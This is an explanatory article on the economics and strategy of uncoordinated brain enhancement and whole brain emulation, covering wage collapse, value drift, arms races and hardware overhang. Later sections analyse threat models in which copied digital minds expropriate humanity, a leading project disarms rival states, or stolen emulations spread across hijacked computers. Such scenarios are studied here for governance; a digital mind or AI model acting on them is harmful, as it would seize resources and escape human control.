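# Risks and Governance of Uncoordinated Human Brain Enhancement and Mind Uploading

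## What the technologies are and what coordination would mean

Human brain enhancement means raising a person's memory, attention or reasoning above that person's normal level. Mind uploading is a hypothetical further step, in which a computer runs a model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Its technical name is whole brain emulation, and the resulting mind is called an emulation or upload (some authors write "em"). Some students already take stimulants before exams, and companies implant electrodes in human brains, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

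Since the 1990s, a small number of economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen if firms and states developed these technologies separately, each for its own reasons. Some think this could create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others accept many of the same premises but conclude that trying to hold the technologies back would make matters worse.

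### Enhancement and brain-computer interfaces

Cognitive enhancement is the closest of these technologies to present practice. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) define it so broadly that it includes school, coffee and the World Wide Web. They call such methods conventional and note that hardly anyone objects to them. The moral and legal debate is about drugs, implants, direct brain-computer links and genetic engineering. In the narrower sense that matters for governance, cognitive enhancement means using drugs, stimulation, implants or genetic methods to improve memory, attention or reasoning.

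Cognitive enhancement drugs have small effects. Bostrom and Roache put the typical reported gain at 10 to 20 percent on some laboratory task, while memory tricks can improve performance on a narrow memorization task by more than 1,000 percent. They still take drugs seriously because a pill that improves working memory slightly should help with every task that uses it. Genetic methods take longer to work. Parents who use embryo selection create several embryos by in vitro fertilization, test their genes and implant the one they prefer, so any effect on adult abilities takes about two decades to appear.

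A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. It can be used for treatment or enhancement. Implanted interfaces usually rely on fine threads that carry electrodes. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), these implants usually record up to about 1,000 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at a time. The threads damage the tissue they pass through, and it is often hard to tell which neuron produced which signal. Such an implant gives a living brain a new channel to the outside but comes nowhere near copying the brain.

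### How whole brain emulation would work

Emulation would copy the brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will probably invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

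The work starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure. They can then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each with an electron microscope, or soak it in a swellable polymer that enlarges it up to twenty times, until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the connections between neurons. Expanded tissue can also take fluorescent labels for particular proteins, while electron microscopes produce only greyscale images. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people check for places where it has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

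A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires, how quickly it recovers or how its connections change with experience. A working model needs those rules, and working them out is called functionalization. For small animals, researchers can record neurons in the living brain, map the same brain after death, and adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings. No method can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, so modellers would have to infer the neurons' behaviour from structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. The finished model also needs a simulated or robotic body and an environment to act in.

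Mapping a brain at this resolution destroys it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that tiny medical devices might someday scan a living brain, but that this would be much harder than slicing. With present methods, the first person to be uploaded would have to be already dead or willing to die.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they change, could be enough to emulate it, even if nobody knew how those parts produce intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson made the same point earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), comparing uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. This assumes that there is some level of detail, above that of individual atoms, at which a model can leave out everything smaller and still behave correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that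 whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

Brain emulation could succeed without copying a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan, and a database combining them. Next comes a model with basic brain activity such as sleep and waking, then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then one recognizable as a single individual. They leave aside whether the result would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly pool data from many brains. A generic emulation might still do a person's job, though it would not make anyone immortal. A partial brain emulation could also have large effects. It is software, or the knowledge needed to write it, that reproduces some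 of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing a person.

### What changes when a mind is software

If a computer can read out the full state of an emulation, it can store that state and load it elsewhere. Hanson worked out most of the consequences in 1994. A stored state serves as a backup if the running version is lost. Loading it while the original still runs produces two minds that are identical at first and diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or training, so a copied contract lawyer can practise at once. Stopping the program and saving its state pauses the mind, which would experience no passage of time until someone restarted it.

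An upload's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson considered an upload that runs about 260 times faster than a human brain and so would experience more than eight months in one calendar day. Faster minds would find ordinary computers slow, and the Earth would seem larger to them because messages would seem to take longer to cross it.

Whoever controls the machine has these powers, and that need not be the emulated person. Hanson worried that pirates could steal one copy and put millions of duplicates to forced labour. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an employer could save an emulation when it is fresh and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. No drug or implant allows anything comparable, because each enhanced person still has one body and lives at one speed.

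### What "uncoordinated" means

Development is uncoordinated when parties decide separately whether and how to proceed, without a binding agreement on pace, safety or use. The parties may be governments, firms or, for embryo selection, parents. An agreement on pace might ban scanning human brains for emulation until a set date. An agreement on safety might require animal tests first, and one on use might forbid military emulations or limit copying.

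Coordination need not mean prohibition or require a world government, though one proposal comes fairly close to requiring one. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that under some conditions only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, whatever its form, could keep competition from eliminating what people value. National law is a more familiar form of coordination, but it coordinates only the parties inside one country. Hanson opposed a ban on uploading and also doubted that one could last, because without world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would develop uploads anyway.

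A small example shows when the lack of an agreement does harm. Countries A and B are rivals, and each must decide whether to enhance its population. Suppose a country that enhances gains 1 in productivity but loses 3 through expense, side effects and social division, for a net loss of 2. If only one country enhances, it also gains 3 in trade and military strength, and its rival loses 3. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell gives A's result first.

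| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A enhances** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A does better by enhancing whether B refrains (1 against 0) or enhances (−2 against −3). The same is true for B, so both enhance and end at −2, although each would have preferred the 0 they would get if both refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refrain does not solve it, since each side still gains 1 by breaking the promise. A penalty larger than 1 would solve it if both sides expected someone to enforce it.

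If *n* is the net effect of enhancement on the country that adopts it, and *r* is the advantage of being ahead, the dilemma exists only when *n* is below zero and *n* + *r* is above zero. In other words, enhancement must be bad in itself, but the advantage of being ahead must be large enough that countries adopt it anyway.

If the benefit rises from 1 to 5 and nothing else changes, *n* becomes +2. *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects* (Anomaly and Jones, 2020) gives a reason why the benefit might be larger than it first appears. It argues that traits like intelligence help the people around those who have them, partly because more intelligent groups cooperate better, which adds to trust and prosperity.

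| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 5 |
| **A enhances** | 5, −3 | 2, 2 |

Both countries still enhance, but now a treaty against enhancement would leave each of them 2 worse off. The dilemma also disappears if enhancement stays harmful but rivalry matters less. With *n* at −2 and *r* at 1, a country that enhanced alone would end at −1, so neither country enhances and they don't need a treaty.

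Much of the disagreement about control is therefore about which table applies. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, quotes a commentator in *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction* who compares genetic enhancement to the nuclear arms race and expects that once one country starts, others will immediately try to keep up. That comparison holds only if the first table applies. Generations may also be rivals. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each cohort risks losing out to the next, better-enhanced one.

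The example assumes that A and B choose only once. Countries that face the same choice year after year can retaliate, and the threat of retaliation sometimes restrains rivals without a treaty. The tables also count only what happens to A and B. If the harm falls on future generations, or on the emulations themselves, both governments could be content with an outcome that is bad overall.

### How the debate developed

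Hanson's 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy* framed the later debate. He assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence and predicted a population explosion and falling wages, but still argued against delay. Ten years later, Bostrom started from similar economics but concluded that unguided competition might favour minds with nothing in them worth valuing.

Neither text covered much neuroscience. The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom did, drawing on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. That workshop deliberately left out ethics and social consequences. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues also leaves them out. Shulman revived the strategic question in 2010 with the idea of a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. He thought such groups could make both tyranny and international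 agreement easier. Hanson answered him at length in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the danger depends on the order in which the supporting technologies mature and on whether computers can be made secure. They leaned towards developing emulation sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual, which is close to Hanson's older argument against delay. The recent debate has shifted to artificial intelligence. Posts such as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argue that partial emulations would come first and speed up the development of dangerous AI.

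### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has observed an economy or a war with emulations in it, so the case for catastrophe rests mostly on economic and strategic arguments. These can show what would follow if, for example, copying were cheap or whoever is ahead had a large advantage, but not whether those assumptions will hold. Ethical arguments can establish whom an outcome would wrong, if anyone, but not how likely it is.

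Cost models and expert forecasts use past rates of improvement to estimate future dates and prices. They can rule out some timetables, but they fail when the real obstacle is something nobody has been measuring. Trials of drugs and devices, and demonstrations in small animals, are the only direct measurements available. They establish what works now, usually under laboratory conditions, and applying results from a fruit fly to a person requires further argument. The record of laws and earlier restraint can show under what conditions states have managed or failed to hold back a technology. How far those lessons apply here depends on how closely the older technology resembles a mind that its owner can copy.

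## Economic theory: competition among minds that can be copied

If an emulation can earn more than it costs to run, someone can profit by copying it. Hanson's prediction of falling wages follows from this incentive, as does much of Bostrom's worry about unguided competition.

### How copying lowers wages

Suppose, for illustration, that hardware and power for one emulated contract lawyer cost $1,000 a year, and that contract lawyers earn $100,000. An investor can lend the lawyer the price of a copy and collect much of the $99,000 difference. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the wage slightly, but copying is still profitable at $50,000 and at $5,000. It stops when the wage nears $1,000, because a copy that earns less cannot pay for its own hardware and power.

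Hanson imagined a lawyer who does not particularly want more company. She would agree to be copied if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, even if it started out in debt. Most emulations might refuse such terms, but that would not keep wages up, since copies of the few who accepted could fill every vacancy. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person. Many human lawyers would be out of work even though there would be more lawyers than before.

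He later gave the technology site Gizmodo a fuller formula:

*w* = *h* + *T*/*N* + *m*

Here *w* is the wage for a type of job, *h* the cost of hardware for one emulation, *T* the cost of training one for the job, *N* the number of trained copies, and *m* the extra needed to get a second good emulation to compete. If *h* is $1,000 and $2 million in training costs must be recovered in a year, 10,000 copies bring the wage to $1,200 plus *m*. If the job has room for only ten copies, the same training adds $200,000 to each wage. Rare specialisms would stay expensive, though the extra would go to whoever had paid for the training.

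In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of about 1,000 people compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. In a passage that Econlib reprinted, he said this requires that enough emulations be willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. The second condition looks doubtful in the first years, so his forecast is safer for a mature market. If only three people in a trade have been emulated, they can agree to limit how many copies are made, and Hanson thought in 1994 that some families of copies would centralize that decision to control prices.

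Few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay today, but Hanson expected selection to change that. Employers would make the most copies of people who accepted the lowest pay, so the emulated population would soon share those people's values. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, because they would be the most likely to repay a loan. Emulations who copied themselves merely because they liked having copies would lose out in the long run by spending money on unprofitable copies. The survivors would be those whose habits gave their line of copies the best long-run financial return, and they would take only as much leisure as was profitable. In *The Age of Em*, a typical emulation works perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. Hanson also expected the survivors to regard the deletion of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken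 party. Shulman's superorganisms would depend on the same attitude.

### Population growth against economic growth

Bostrom noted that average income can rise only while output grows faster than population. The table shows average income, starting at $40,960, for a population of emulations that doubles every month in an economy that doubles every year.

| Months | Population | Output | Income per head |
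|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | $40,960 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.06 | $21,698 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.19 | $6,089 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.41 | $905 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2.00 | $20 |

After twelve months, income per head is 2/4,096, or 1/2,048, of what it was. Copying would slow down before then. If an emulation costs $1,000 a year to run, income per head falls to that level just before the end of the sixth month, and from then on the population can grow only as fast as output.

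Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, since factories could turn out workers as quickly as machines. Wages would still stay low, because competition would hold them near the cost of hardware and the population would grow as fast as output. The growth rate matters much more to people who own capital, and it is the least secure of Hanson's numbers. He infers it from the time factories take to produce their own mass in machines and from the jumps in growth that came with farming and then industry, but two jumps are very little to extrapolate from. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2016), objects that zoning, scarce materials and any crucial task that emulations do badly would each hold growth back. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate.

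Humans have escaped this trap for the past two centuries partly because they do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted that would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Most people have no such wish because human desires evolved under different conditions, a mismatch Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, are an exception, with an average of nine children per woman. Biology also limits a couple to about one child per year, and each child takes about fifteen years to mature.

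Copying removes that limit on how fast a population can grow, since a copy is an adult from its first moment. Bostrom thinks an emulated population could double in days or less. Even if most emulations don't want copies of themselves, selection favours the few that want many, or that accept an investor's offer to make them, and these soon outnumber everyone else. A welfare programme that guaranteed every emulation an income without limiting copying would quickly go bankrupt.

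Settling space would only postpone the problem. If settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows as the cube of time. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year of expansion, their resources would increase eightfold, while a population growing 1 percent a year would increase about 21,000-fold. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial, so high incomes cannot last forever unless something restrains reproduction. Better technology could get more out of each resource, but Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), doubts that growth can continue at familiar rates for another ten thousand years. This is the strongest of the economic arguments, but it applies equally to slow-breeding humans and has little bearing on the next century.

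### Minds that competition might remove

Low wages alone would not make the future worthless. Bostrom worries that competitive pressure could also turn the traits people value into a handicap, and he describes two ways this could happen.

He calls the first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Researchers learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind, such as its arithmetic or its language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. Emulations first rent an arithmetic module to do their accounts. Later they hire a language module to phrase their thoughts, and finally they leave their personal decisions to an executive module that reads their goals. Those who insist on doing things for themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be much intelligent activity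 and wealth, but no conscious being to benefit from it.

For this to happen, minds must be divisible into modules that work well with modules from other minds, and the resulting combinations must lack consciousness. Bostrom grants that if modules have to fit closely together, the most efficient grouping might be about the size of a human mind. Hanson thinks brains are too complex for much rearrangement. In *The Age of Em*, he considers emulations unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely, and more likely to become less inclined toward art, sex or parenting. He wrote in 1994 that the era he was describing would end once people could split off parts of minds, so the outsourcing Bostrom describes may come after that era.

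The other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", requires less. Emulations stay whole and conscious but do only repetitive work, because humour, friendship, games and art are no longer profitable. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that Hanson's own premises lead to this scenario. A simulated stimulant could act only on the brain region where it helps. Emulations have no bodies to harm and have backups in case of damage, so employers would have every reason to keep them on it. An employer who also controlled a worker's reward centre could make the worker want to think only about the task. Alexander imagines an end state in which firms sell only to other firms and nobody consumes anything for its own sake.

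Valued minds could be outcompeted in two senses. They could lose what they own and die out, as less efficient species usually do. They could also survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. For example, two groups might start with equal wealth. One spends freely on play and grows richer by 2 percent a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows richer by 10 percent. After a century, the first group is seven times as rich as it was but owns about 0.05 percent of their combined wealth.

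Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the second group takes up matter and energy that the first would have put to better use. Whether he is right depends partly on how much it matters morally that some lives never come to exist. Someone who cares only about how well existing people live could call a sevenfold gain progress. It also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bostrom accepts that agents with no valuable experiences can be a net benefit if they increase the total resources available, so a falling share is not harmful in itself.

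### Whether property and markets would protect valued lives

Bostrom gives three reasons why it might not be enough for people who value play to pay for it with their own money, as they do now.

Property rights may not hold. Agents who care only about growth could take what others own through a coup, small thefts, or laws they get governments to pass in their favour. Others would steal from them too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain more than it loses. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover resources that nobody owns yet, especially those in space.

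Hanson answers that groups who could rob others rarely do. Short people do not kill tall people and take their belongings, because they have close friends who are tall and because another group, such as blond people, might be targeted next. In *The Age of Em* he compares humans to retirees, who no longer earn wages but whom workers seldom rob. Emulations would depend on the same courts and banks as humans and would expect to retire too, so they would have reason to leave human property alone.

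Caplan replies that thousands of years would pass for fast emulations in one human year. He calculates that if about 100 generations of them live in that time, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent. The 0.5 percent is only illustrative, and at 0.05 percent the result falls to about 5 percent. The calculation also treats each generation's choice as independent, although a long record of secure property might make seizure less likely. Caplan himself does not expect expropriation, because he thinks employers would select emulations for docility. But he is right that a legal order that can be trusted for a human lifetime may be too fragile to last through one human year of emulation history.

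Bostrom thinks the valued minds might survive even open war. Each side would include a mix of valued minds and others, and some who care about play might bargain their way into the winning alliance.

His next reason is value drift, in which what a mind or population wants changes gradually without anyone choosing or approving the change beforehand. If 1 percent of those who value play lose interest in each generation and nobody returns, 37 percent of the group remain after 100 generations and fewer than 1 percent after 500. If 0.1 percent of those who don't value play return to it in each generation, the group levels off at about 9 percent of the population. Drift alone therefore doesn't eliminate the group as long as some people return. The group disappears only if those who leave also earn more or copy themselves faster.

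Copying could slow value drift as well as speed it up. A new copy has exactly the values of its original, and software can check it for errors, so emulations could pass on their values far more reliably than parents do. Random error is therefore a weaker reason to expect drift than learning, enhancement and the mixing of modules, whose effects nobody can fully predict. Faithful copying also preserves whatever employers selected for, which in Hanson's scenario is a willingness to work for very little.

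Bostrom's last reason is that the survival of valued ways of living may be a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they helped pay. If a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that playful minds exist in the distant future, and a fund of $10 million would do it, the fund would be worth ten times its cost. But a $10 gift brings the fund only one-millionth of the way to its goal, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver, so each person keeps the money and the fund fails.

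The free-rider problem is standard economics and depends least on guesses about emulations. But people who enjoy dancing pay for their own dancing, which involves no free-rider problem. The problem arises only if private enjoyment would die out for some other reason, such as theft, drift or selection. Governments can also fund public goods through taxes, but Bostrom thinks a country that taxed its most productive minds to support the others would fall behind countries that did not, which is why he proposes a singleton.

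### Play as a signal

Play might also survive because it is useful. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a fit bird can carry one, and poetry, wit and lavish parties may likewise signal qualities that others cannot see directly. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without mating. Second, emulations could let an auditor inspect their minds and certify their abilities, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's watch. Third, a display that uses up resources need not have any value in itself. For example, in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth.

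The answer about mating is weaker than it looks, because people also show off to employers, allies and rivals. The point about auditors is stronger, and it is partly consistent with Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em*. He expects emulations to still show off, notably through clever speech, but less than humans do, because they will be poorer and know each other better.

Bostrom does not predict either of his scenarios (his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen"), and he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that future competition will favour such minds. He argues against confidence that evolution leads to better things. He adds that the long record of progress on Earth is poor evidence for that confidence, because anyone able to look back would find a record of success even if intelligent life almost always died out early.

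### Hanson's defence and his debate with Hughes

Hanson accepts that wages would be low and selection strong, but thinks the resulting world could be worth having. Emulations would be poor only in that they earned little more than their running costs. They need not go hungry, fall ill or live in dirt, and they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. In his view, an emulation who makes many copies has chosen many poorer lives over one rich one, much as parents give up money and free time for children. Alexander concedes that a world of people who are happy working eighteen hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, but he would still defend his own values against it, however provincial they are.

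Hanson argued that employers today hardly ever use pain to motivate skilled workers, so it probably does not work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if treated this way, but that Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Hanson's pleasant scenario therefore depends on emulations being able to leave an employer.

Humans would lose their wages but could live on investments. If returns kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Hanson concluded that property, contract and trade could leave almost everyone better off if people diversified their wealth in time, for instance by swapping part of their future wages for shares in a fund. If politicians had to act, he preferred a tax on emulations to a ban. A person who starts with no capital, however, would earn no such returns. According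 to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, biological humans might lead poor and meagre lives in a world with many competing powers.

The bioethicist James Hughes objected to Hanson's scenario mainly because of inequality, calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. The two later argued about it by email. In the edited transcript (Hanson and Hughes, 2006), Hanson says that he was mainly forecasting. He explains that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated model because it is the simplest, and then ask what each policy would change. Hughes remained sceptical because the 1994 paper had also argued that nearly everyone could gain.

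Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him who the poor were. A single copy has a tiny income, but a family of a million copies may together be rich. A human has a much larger income than any copy but also needs much more to live on. A tax on emulations to support humans would take from the poorer individuals. Hughes replied that he could favour rough equality without first settling such cases, though he admitted he did not know whether to treat a family of copies as one rich person or a vast number of poor ones.

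Hanson and Hughes differed more deeply about population. Hanson argued that wages can stay far above running costs only if somebody prevents the vast majority of possible emulations from existing. He considered that a loss because he thought it was good to create lives worth living. Hughes argued that people who do not exist have no rights, so a limit on copying makes sense. He also proposed a law requiring emulations to spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves.

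Hanson used an example to show how hard a minimum wage would be to enforce. Suppose hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year, the minimum wage is $100 a year, and an emulation called John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. Secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. The authorities would have to inspect every computer that could run emulations efficiently, or work out how many workers it took to make each product. They would also have to prevent any territory from exempting itself, so Hanson concluded that a minimum wage would require global governance, and Hughes agreed. Hanson thought regulation could hardly raise wages to more than ten times the unregulated level, while Hughes wanted states to become better at enforcing such laws.

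### What changes if AI arrives first

Hanson still assumed in *The Age of Em* that emulations would arrive before AI was halfway to human ability. He relied on informal conversations with AI researchers, who told him that their fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way there in twenty years. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within fifty years. He added that engineers usually build a working machine before they can copy the biological version, as when the Wright brothers took inspiration from birds but built an aeroplane that did not flap its wings.

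By 2026 this objection was much stronger, because AI had advanced quickly while human emulation remained far off. AI that can do most human work will probably exist before emulations do, and will probably cost less. Human brains evolved under tight physical constraints, and a faithful emulation has to reproduce even the large share of their activity that has nothing to do with abstract thought. An employer who can rent AI built for legal work has little reason to use an emulated lawyer instead. Emulations would find work only where somebody wanted a human mind or a particular person, so they would never dominate the labour market.

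Human wages could still fall. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines in general. In the model, machines at first raise human wages by making the remaining human work more productive, but once they can replace people in most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Bostrom's argument also requires only agents that reproduce quickly, and he mentions artificial intelligences alongside uploads. The objection removes only Hanson's selection among copied people for those who will work hardest for the least pay. That selection could still happen if governments held AI back for long enough while allowing emulation, or if emulations became cheap enough to compete with AI.

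## Strategic theory: races, theft and war between states with emulations

Hanson expects property to survive because humans and emulations would depend on the same courts, but rival states have no court above them. A state with a large lead in emulations might be able to disarm the others, and a state that feared this would have reason to rush its own programme or steal someone else's. The danger depends a good deal on how suddenly emulations arrive.

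### Why the order of discoveries matters

A human emulation needs affordable computing, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The transition is gentlest if affordable computing comes last, because researchers will already have emulated mice and everyone can see that humans will follow once machines are cheap enough. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, a contribution to a 2008 online debate about emulation, the economist James Miller imagined a first emulation that needs about $3 billion worth of rented hardware and takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. No one would lose a job to such a machine, but Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* (2008) describes emulated workers gradually displacing human ones as computers get cheaper.

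If neuroscience instead matures last, Hanson wrote, one group might make the final modelling breakthrough when the computers to run an emulation already cost far less than a human wage. That group could suddenly become enormously rich and spend the money as it chose.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose the computing for one emulation costs $1 million a year, this cost halves every two years, and the winning group has $100 million a year to spend.

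| Years from $1 million computing to the last breakthrough | Cost of one emulation | Emulations the group can run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 100 |
| 10 | $31,250 | 3,200 |
| 20 | $977 | about 102,000 |

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, used the term "hardware overhang" for computing power that accumulates before anyone knows how to use it. His post, based on a talk he gave with Shulman, was mainly about AI, but he noted that emulations could have an overhang too. He worried that a field with decades of disappointing results might suddenly succeed when few people were still watching it and the winner had a strong incentive to skimp on safety. One remedy was to slow the improvement of computers, but he doubted anyone would want to. The other was to work harder on scanning and neuroscience, so that emulation would arrive while computing power was still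 the bottleneck.

This reasoning underlies Eckersley and Sandberg's view that sooner is probably safer. It is sound, but its conclusion depends on which obstacle is overcome last. Computing has become much cheaper since they wrote in 2014, while nobody has solved functionalization for a mammal's brain. If functionalization remains the last obstacle, a gradual arrival may already be becoming less likely, though faster neuroscience would still keep the overhang from growing.

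Sandberg (2014) pointed out in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that if scanning comes last, a few brains might serve as templates for a great many emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably a stock of scans from many people would make it harder for one person's copies to dominate. Eckersley and Sandberg called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario, and it is hard to reconcile with their main advice. Scanning first and understanding later also produces the most sudden change, unless computing matures last.

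### Whether a small lead would grow

A breakthrough threatens other states only if the group that makes it can stay ahead. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman's contribution to the 2008 debate, considers the first project whose emulations can do skilled work, including designing better emulations, for less than human researchers cost. Until then, a few thousand people have been making steady progress. With enough hardware, the project can assign a far larger and better workforce to the same task, because it can copy its best people. Each software improvement then makes the whole workforce more productive, so the next one comes sooner. Shulman expected this process to reinforce itself if the project had a lot of hardware, though with little it might stall once the workers had found the easy improvements.

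Hanson thought this was a basic economic mistake. Suppose an emulated researcher costs $1,000 a year to run and would rent for $50,000. An owner who keeps her for in-house research gives up $50,000 in rent, which is what a rival would pay to hire her. The owner profits from having made the emulation but gains no special advantage in research. Miller added that a firm with a worse design could borrow enough to catch up, as long as lenders expected it to be profitable eventually.

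Shulman answered that the leader would not rent its emulations out, because renters might copy the software and end its monopoly. It could instead sell their work anonymously over the internet and spend the proceeds on more hardware. He also doubted that loans would work normally, because lenders need courts to make borrowers repay, and a project far enough ahead could ignore the courts. Hanson's argument applies to an open market in emulated labour, so Shulman has the better case for as long as the leader can keep its secret. It is hard to say how long that would be, or how quickly extra researchers would produce results.

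Under extreme assumptions, even a one-day lead could be enough. Hanson quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a group one day ahead that already has advanced nanotechnology and soon runs its emulations a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, an emulation would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Shulman's argument does not depend on assumptions this extreme.

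Governments would probably intervene in such a project. Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalize the firm. Miller expected governments to spend trillions once it was clear that cheap emulations were coming. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would face a prisoner's dilemma in which neither took the time to ensure its emulations were friendly.

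Hanson replied that there need not be a race. In *Total Tech Wars* he argues that people can treat any important technology as a fight to the death, and that a total war exists as soon as one substantial group believes in it. New technology also makes it less certain who will win a conflict, which gives hope to the side that is behind and frightens the side that is ahead. Governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races they thought they had to win, and Hanson thinks they usually overestimate the value of being first. He says anyone who expects emulation to be different should explain why, and warns that careless talk of war could help start one.

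Shulman did give an explanation, which is that emulations can improve emulations. Hanson's warning still matters because a state may act on that theory and start a race before anyone knows whether it is true.

The nuclear record gives some idea of how long a lead might last. The first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, as Shulman and Armstrong (2011) note in a summary of their work on AI arms races. The Soviet Union needed four years even with spies inside the American programme. Shulman and Armstrong argue that if AI greatly sped up research, a delay of a few years, or even months, could leave a rival many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely, which a single new weapon would probably not allow.

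Emulations might shorten such a lead because they are easy to copy. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium to use the American bomb design its spies had stolen, whereas a stolen emulation is a trained worker who can start as soon as someone provides a computer.

### Theft and the case for open development

Eckersley and Sandberg thought much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but it is more likely to upset the balance between states if processor time is easy to steal.

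Once wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware, an honest owner earns little from running an emulation. A thief who runs the same emulation on other people's machines pays nothing for hardware and so keeps the whole wage. The thief can also use copies to break into more machines, and the stolen workforce could spread from one machine to the next.

Emulations would also be worth stealing. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which covers digital minds of all kinds, including AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that a country's wealth might consist largely of the skills its digital minds embody, so one act of piracy could wipe much of it out. Conquest would also be more profitable than it is now. Massacring a human population destroys the economy the attacker wanted to capture, whereas an attacker who replaced a population of emulations and left the hardware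 intact would take over a working economy. A single flaw in widely used software could expose many computers at once, and a victim that could not identify the attacker would not know whom to retaliate against.

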